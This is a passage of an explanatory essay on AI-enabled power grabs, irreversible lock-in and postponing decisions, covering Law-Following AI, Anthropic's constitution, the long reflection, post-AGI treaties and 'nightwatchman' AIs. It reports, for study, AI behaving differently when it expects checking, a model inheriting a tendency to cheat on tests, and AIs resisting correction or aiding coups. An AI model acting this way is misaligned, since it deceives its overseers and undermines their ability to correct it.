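They accept it for some problems. There is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion. They sometimes recommend delaying a problem, where possible, so that people have better AI when they must deal with it.

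Concentration of power is different because it affects whom a superintelligence will help. "We" will have aligned superintelligence only if a small group hasn't already taken control of it. A superintelligence aligned with that group would solve the group's problems, including how to stay in power.

Some opportunities will also be gone by the time such help exists. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, which could affect how many drones they build later. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Political leaders and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so many of those in charge when an intelligence explosion begins could still be in charge when it ends. AI researchers could together refuse to work for reckless companies or governments,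 but they lose that power once AI can do their research. Deals to share power also have to be made before anyone has won, because the winner would have no reason to sign one.

Defenders of the all-or-nothing view could reply that superintelligence should serve humanity as a whole, in which case no tyrant would control it. That would help a great deal, but solving the technical problem of alignment would not ensure it. Someone would still have to choose that goal and stop a government or company from substituting another.

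A better argument for working on alignment first is that nobody can give an AI good goals without knowing how to give it any goals at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree, but deny that this makes the choice of goals unimportant. Someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely can still reasonably spend most of their effort on alignment. The argument for working on power grabs is that alignment doesn't solve that problem, and that much of the work to prevent them has to happen beforehand.

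### Obedience or principle?

Some measures that reduce the risk of AI takeover increase the risk that a few people seize power, and vice versa. To prevent AI takeover, we want AI that follows instructions and lets its developers retrain it or shut it down, but a usurper would want the same. AI that refused on principle to help with a coup would be a real obstacle to usurpers, but it might resist correction if its principles turned out to be slightly wrong.

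MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, who then orders something that might breach the Constitution. The AI needs a rule for how confident it must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. If it has to be certain, it will help with almost any coup backed by a clever legal argument. But it will obstruct lawful government if a slight doubt is enough, because a good lawyer can raise a slight doubt about almost anything a president does.

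One answer is the "Law-Following AI" proposed by O'Keefe et al. (2025), which would be loyal to its principals but refuse to do anything illegal for them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Law-Following AI* explains that the proposal is for high-stakes settings such as government, and that the laws to be followed include core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Modern AI can read laws written in ordinary language, so programmers would not have to translate each statute into code.

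The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* gives several reasons for having AI follow law rather than morality. Law comes from a small set of authoritative sources, it is usually more precise than moral principle, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. No comparable list of moral rules is generally accepted. Following the law gives an AI a basis for refusing orders that doesn't depend on its own moral opinions, which should reassure people who worry about those opinions. The reassurance is limited, because a misaligned system could obey the law only when it expected someone to check.

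In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, Davidson (2026) tests this answer with invented scenarios. In one, a general controls a corps of autonomous vehicles and drones through an AI. The general says foreign agents have compromised the government and orders the AI to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam congressional communications and disperse protesters. A law-following AI should refuse, as a conscientious officer would.

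Davidson then gives the general an authenticated memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, stating that the deployment is lawful. The AI thinks the memo's reasoning is bad but doesn't know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. If it defers to the memo, it may help overthrow the government. If it refuses, it puts its own reading of the law above that of the officials whose job is to interpret it, which people worried about AI takeover don't want AI to do. A reader of Davidson's post added that a model could behave correctly in every ordinary test without anyone knowing how it would act if the legal authorities themselves were deceiving it.

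In another scenario, no one does anything illegal. The US military is fully automated, but thousands of officers each command a part of it. An AI receives a lawful, verified order to connect everything to a single terminal. Anyone holding that terminal, even a thief, could then command the whole force. The AI has no evidence of bad intent, but carrying out the order would remove the last protection against a coup. Davidson attributes the problem to laws that were not written for machines with these abilities. Better laws would help. So would AI that refused to assist extreme concentrations of power even where they were legal, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, but this would give AI still more discretion over what governments may do. Davidson offers no solutions, and it's hard to see how any rule could handle all these cases well.

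Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to combine the two approaches in the constitution it published in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that power grabs have traditionally needed. Under the constitution, whether power is legitimate depends on how people gain it, whether courts, elections or other checks can hold them to account, and how openly they act.

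The constitution generally places safety above Claude's other ethical judgements, which means Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it. Claude may object and decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction.

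This makes Claude something like a conscientious objector, and it avoids much of the conflict, since an AI that merely declines to act is far less dangerous than one that fights back. But a usurper can respond to a refusal by retraining the model until it agrees. The constitution partly addresses this by instructing Claude to withdraw its help if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authority, but even then Claude should not resist retraining. Refusal can therefore delay a coup and force the plotters to involve more people, any of whom might reveal the plot. Whether it can do more depends on the institutions that determine who can order the retraining.

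The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and a military general would probably use a specialised one. In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, another Forethought piece, Stefan Torges argues that companies can't police how governments use AI in the military, intelligence and law enforcement, and that legislatures largely can't see it. He therefore suggests legislation, mutual oversight among the branches of government, behaviour rules written specifically for government systems, and a stronger civil society.

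### Have priorities changed?

There are some signs that priorities have changed. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, now has a problem profile on extreme power concentration, separate from its profile on AI systems that seek power themselves. It also recorded a podcast with Davidson about the coups report. The profile is the clearest documented change, because the organisation's purpose is to recommend problems to work on, but it doesn't show how many people have followed the advice.

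Academic interest is small but growing. More than forty scholars, mostly from law and computer science, attended the first workshop on law-following AI at Cambridge in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI, which hosted the workshop, says the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency supported it. Much of the growth seems to come from people new to the subject, and legal scholars who take it up have not necessarily given up other work.

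Forethought's own output is weaker evidence of a shift, because its researchers helped make the case. There is even less evidence about funding. A funder can call concentrated power a serious risk without moving money from alignment or biosecurity, and there is little public information on how much any large funder has moved.

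## Should irreversible decisions be postponed?

If AGI could make some decisions permanent, and nobody yet knows which future would be best, an obvious response is to postpone those decisions. Philosophers had proposed this on a very large scale before the 2022 paper on lock-in.

### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity proceed in three phases, the first of which is to reach safety from existential catastrophe. *What is existential security*, a forum post about the book, stresses that the risk must become low and stay low, because even a small, steady risk adds up. At a risk of 0.1% per century, humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

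In the second phase, the long reflection, people would work out what they truly want. They would start pursuing it only in the third phase. Until then, they would avoid any bold step that could lock in much of humanity's future, such as redesigning human biology, unless they were confident about their broad aims.

Proposals for a long reflection differ widely on how long it might take. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea, including interviews in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps even a million. Earth should remain habitable for at least half a billion years, so a million years of reflection would use up at most 0.2% of the time available.

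MacAskill wants such a period mainly because even careful thinkers make terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and we are probably making errors that later generations will find just as shocking. He also thought it reckless to tell a superintelligent AI to find out what is right and then do it. He would rather have AI supply the arguments while people make the judgements, at least at first.

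People might still disagree after 10,000 years of reflection. MacAskill hoped that well-informed people would converge on the correct moral view if there is one, and said that if they didn't, he would doubt that there is. People who still disagreed could compromise by letting different parts of civilisation pursue different values. This would be a decent result, but they could have done it without waiting that long. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, another forum post, makes a more pessimistic case: humans are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and might fail to fix such flaws even with a long effort.

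Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, pointed out another weakness in the plan to let our descendants decide. If thoughtful, open-minded people are going to control the future, most of the worst outcomes are already ruled out. The danger is that something irreversible happens without such people in charge, and the plan does little to prevent that.

### Could the pause become permanent?

Robin Hanson attacked the whole proposal in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argued that most irreversible change comes from many small choices that push in the same direction, rather than from a single momentous decision. Within a few decades, the result is too hard to undo. For example, no single decision led the world to rebuild its cities around the car. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics,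 and Hanson thinks that coordination would deserve the name "world government".

People who grew up during the long reflection might come to see a static world as normal and even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely, and it would itself become a lock-in. Felix Stocker, a critic whom Hanson quotes, asked why people capable of doing philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

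The order of the phases is also a problem. The EA Forum's entry on the *Long reflection* notes that humanity may have to make irreversible decisions about global government, space or cognitive enhancement to become safe. The reflection was supposed to inform those decisions.

Ord anticipated part of this. He prefers a bare minimum of binding international rules to a single world state, which could make permanent totalitarianism more likely. His proposal also doesn't obviously require people to stop all lasting change, since cities and languages could keep changing while everyone held off from settling other stars. Hanson allows that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Such a pause would be much easier to arrange than a million years of stasis, but every capable country would still have to cooperate, and the values of the people doing the reflecting would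 keep drifting.

### Viatopia

MacAskill, who once promoted the long reflection with Ord, now uses the broader idea of viatopia, a state from which society can steer towards a near-best future. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares our position to that of lost hikers who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

The long reflection, a stable period of safety and debate before humanity acts on a grand scale, is one proposal for what viatopia could look like. A society could also qualify without such a period, while still growing and experimenting, provided it could recognise and correct its mistakes. Viatopia is also a more demanding goal than Maxipok, since a society could avoid every existential catastrophe and still miss the best futures.

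MacAskill presents it as an alternative to two older approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, and their ideals have tended to look dreadful to later generations. Others prefer to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks this second approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For instance, it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

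It isn't obvious that the idea of viatopia settles the question either. MacAskill's provisional list of its features includes material abundance and very low catastrophic risk, which conflict in his own example. The list also includes keeping many futures possible, helping better arguments win over time, and making these arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. The last is itself a modest lock-in, consistent with the view that some stability is desirable. MacAskill has promised more concrete proposals in later essays.

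### Buying time

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, lists more immediate ways to keep options open. He warns that nobody has examined them closely and that some may do harm.

One way to postpone irreversible decisions is to give major new laws and institutions an expiry date, so that they lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years. The US Constitution has no such clause, but Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, did something similar. Its members started under interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than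 the United States to join. He finds the approach especially attractive for questions we aren't yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AIs should have.

Jefferson's 19-year limit on laws could be far too long during an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a 19-year law would stay in force through about two centuries of progress. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation.

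An expiry date also helps only if somebody can refuse to renew the agreement. Intelsat's members remained independent countries that could bargain over the next agreement, but an institution that controlled superintelligence might have no equals left by the time its mandate expired. Expiry clauses therefore seem more useful against careless drafting than against someone determined to seize power.

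Another proposal is to delay large-scale extraction of space resources and settlement beyond the solar system. Countries could ban some uses of space, require international approval for them, or agree on rules that take effect only once a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill suggests adding a short clause to new space laws that would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, except for purely scientific missions.

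The clause might meet little resistance now, because the officials who write space law don't expect anyone to need it for decades. They could be wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. But a clause that passes for lack of interest may not survive once people start to care about it. The United States already takes a permissive view of private companies extracting resources in space.

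The most general way to buy time is to slow the intelligence explosion. The usual objection is that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like everyone to slow down but fears a rival will race ahead. MacAskill is more optimistic because he thinks few leaders would welcome an economy that doubles every six months, and because spying makes it hard to race in secret. Countries could respond to each other's behaviour over many rounds, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

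A country with a large lead could also slow down without any agreement. In a paper summarised on Forethought's *Our research* page, Avi Parrack argues that the United States probably has a large enough lead to do this, since it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. The main risk he sees is a combination of setbacks, such as slowing down while export controls on chips also fail. The drawback of a large lead is that it brings the leader closer to dominating everyone else.

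MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting an intelligence explosion earlier might also make it more gradual. If companies made more of the possible software improvements now, fewer would remain for AI to make quickly later. This seems risky, since we would lose time to prepare and the explosion might not be any slower.

### When today's defaults stick

Postponing a decision leaves a temporary arrangement in place, and that arrangement may be hard to remove. James Tillman makes this argument about AI companies' rules for their models in Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026). OpenAI writes its rules for models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to revise its constitution for Claude. Tillman nevertheless thinks four kinds of inertia could keep today's rules in place for far more capable systems.

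The first works through training data. Companies train new models partly on the output of old ones, which can pass on the old models' behaviour. In one experiment, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on problems, then trained a second model on its reasoning from only the cases where it hadn't cheated. The second model still picked up the tendency to cheat. Developers can probably correct a specific habit by training against it, but broad attitudes and goals may be harder to change.

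Companies also have institutional reasons to keep their existing rules. Changing them means getting lawyers, engineers and executives to agree again, and replacing rules that have held up in billions of conversations with ones that might fail in unexpected ways. This could matter most in an intelligence explosion. Suppose a model's intelligence doubled every week for ten weeks. Overworked staff might keep the previous version's rules each time because that seemed safest, and end up applying rules written for a chatbot to something a thousand times as intelligent. AI could help rewrite the rules, but staff who feared it was misaligned would have good reason not to let it.

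Users and developers create a third kind of inertia. People complain when a familiar model changes, as OpenAI found when it tried to retire GPT-4o, and programmers build software that relies on models behaving in certain ways. This inertia protects only existing uses, and the most important uses may not exist yet. Public expectations create a fourth kind. If everyone knows that AI models don't favour the government or the company that made them, a leader who demands a loyal model will attract attention.

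That last kind of inertia is a useful protection against power grabs, so Tillman doesn't want companies to eliminate stickiness altogether. He recommends that they prepare for possible urgent changes by writing alternative rules in advance and testing them on smaller models. He also wants them to watch for "wet cement" moments, when AI starts doing something new and nobody has yet set a standard, such as for how an agent should treat people other than its user, including whether it may mislead them.

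AI obedience is the hardest case. Tillman suspects that the best futures may eventually need AI that acts more independently than Claude's constitution now allows, and thinks Anthropic should prepare to make that change. Someone more worried about AI takeover would want this limit on independence to be as hard to change as possible.

### Deals that cannot wait

Waiting sometimes closes off options, although the arguments so far assume that it keeps them open. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse argues that some deals are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out. For example, you can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes.

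*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a possible treaty between the United States and China as one reason some problems can't wait for superintelligence. Suppose that without a treaty, one country would end up controlling all future resources, and that each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of them to a 20% chance of getting them all. If the weaker country has a 20% chance of winning, a treaty could give it 20% of the resources and the stronger country 80%. Neither would give up anything on average, and both would avoid the risk of ending up with almost nothing. After one country has won, it would no longer have a selfish reason to sign.

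Moorhouse offers a way to measure the gain. Suppose the winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each side values every tenfold increase equally. Going from 1 unit to 10,000 takes four such increases, so a 20% chance of winning is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 of an increase, the same as a guaranteed 10^0.8, or about 6 units. The treaty would give the weaker side 2,000. The stronger side's 80% chance is worth 10^3.2, or about 1,585 units, so even the stronger side would accept a guaranteed 20% rather than gamble.

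In general, a side with probability p of winning will accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4p). The gain available from a deal is the amount left after both sides have received their minimum.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's minimum | Underdog's minimum | Gain available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

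The gain shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. Suppose the odds are even today, and both sides know that next year's news will make one of them a 90% favourite. Waiting a year would cut the available gain from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side the news favours. Moorhouse proves that, on these assumptions, waiting can never raise the expected gain, whatever the current odds. A favourite might want to hold out for better terms, but the underdog could offer it a larger share to sign early.

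This is a strong argument against a blanket policy of delay. An early treaty could also leave the world with at least two centres of power, which Moorhouse thinks is better than betting everything on one set of values. But whether rivals would want a treaty depends heavily on how they value resources. A leader who wants as many galaxies as possible, and values each one as much as the last, would be indifferent between a guaranteed 20% of them and a 20% chance of getting them all, and the people who most want total control may be the least interested in sharing it.

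Moorhouse argues for early deals in general because everyone involved expects to benefit and nobody else suffers. That isn't always true of deals between great powers. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the lands beyond Europe that they were starting to explore, which suited both of them but not the people who lived there. Two countries dividing up space would also be allocating something that others could claim.

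Such a treaty would be difficult to enforce, because a side about to win would have a strong reason to break it. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objected that powerful countries often break their promises. Moorhouse suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win by cheating, or that they could jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the agreement. The first option fails if a country can develop a decisive technology in secret. The second would create a very powerful institution that might be impossible to remove. Moorhouse is unsure but more hopeful than not.

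He also considers making the treaty temporary. If a 20-year agreement ends after one side has pulled ahead, the new terms will favour that side, and both may spend the final years racing for the stronger position. To insure the loser, the treaty has to bind the winner after the result is known, which conflicts with MacAskill's advice about expiry dates.

Private deals could work similarly. Suppose two people will each own either 100 units or 10, with equal probability, depending on how rich society becomes. The more cautious one could agree to pay the other 30 units if society becomes rich, in return for 8 if it doesn't. The cautious person then ends up with 70 or 18, and the bolder one with 130 or 2, which is a higher average. People could also trade on moral questions. Someone might care far more about having resources if a certain moral theory is correct. They could agree to gain influence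 if a trusted AI judges the theory correct and give some up if it doesn't. Many of these contracts would involve future income, and courts often won't enforce those.

The greatest danger is that people sign away things whose value they don't understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became very rich. After AGI, people who made such a mistake might have no way to earn the money back.

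Moorhouse therefore proposes several safeguards. People might have to show that they understand a deal before making it. Courts, or an AI that both parties chose in advance, could cancel deals that were clearly foolish given what people knew when they made them. Nobody could stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, and rules could forbid harmful uses of whatever they won. He admits that none of these is foolproof and that they would also block some good deals. They suit private contracts better than treaties, since nobody can force two superpowers to prove that they understand a deal. Moorhouse considers power-sharing between great powers the most promising kind of early deal, and also the hardest to achieve.

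### A guard on every probe

In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor go further and propose a deliberate lock-in to prevent worse ones. They imagine a future in which settlers govern each star system however they like. One rogue system could waste vast resources in a race to claim territory, create enormous suffering or, if physics allows it, destroy everything within reach. They argue that across billions of galaxies, some systems would be bound to go wrong, even if any one of them were very unlikely to. Punishment wouldn't work, because settlers in nearby galaxies might take millions of years to find out.

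They would therefore require every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman. It would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony and enforce a short universal code against seizing others' property, destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering. Settlers could otherwise live as they pleased. The nightwatchman would put a copy of itself on every probe the colony sent out. It could also enforce contracts between distant systems, which would make it easier for people with different values to trade.

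Delaney and Taylor concede that a bad code could last indefinitely. If it were too broad or too hard to change, it could block moral progress, and if it were too narrow or too easy to change, people would find ways around it. Identical nightwatchmen might all share the same bug, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. The system would also need extensive surveillance, which some people would consider a serious loss of freedom. Delaney and Taylor say they would probably oppose the idea without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

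Delaney and Taylor want legitimate authorities to be able to update the code, for example by a universal vote. But news of a vote on Earth would take more than two million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so distant colonies would live for a very long time under whatever rules they left with. The first version of the code therefore matters a great deal, and they think people should reflect carefully before settling it, even if this delays the launch. Every country and company able to launch a probe would also have to wait, because a single probe sent without a nightwatchman could found colonies that nobody would ever catch.
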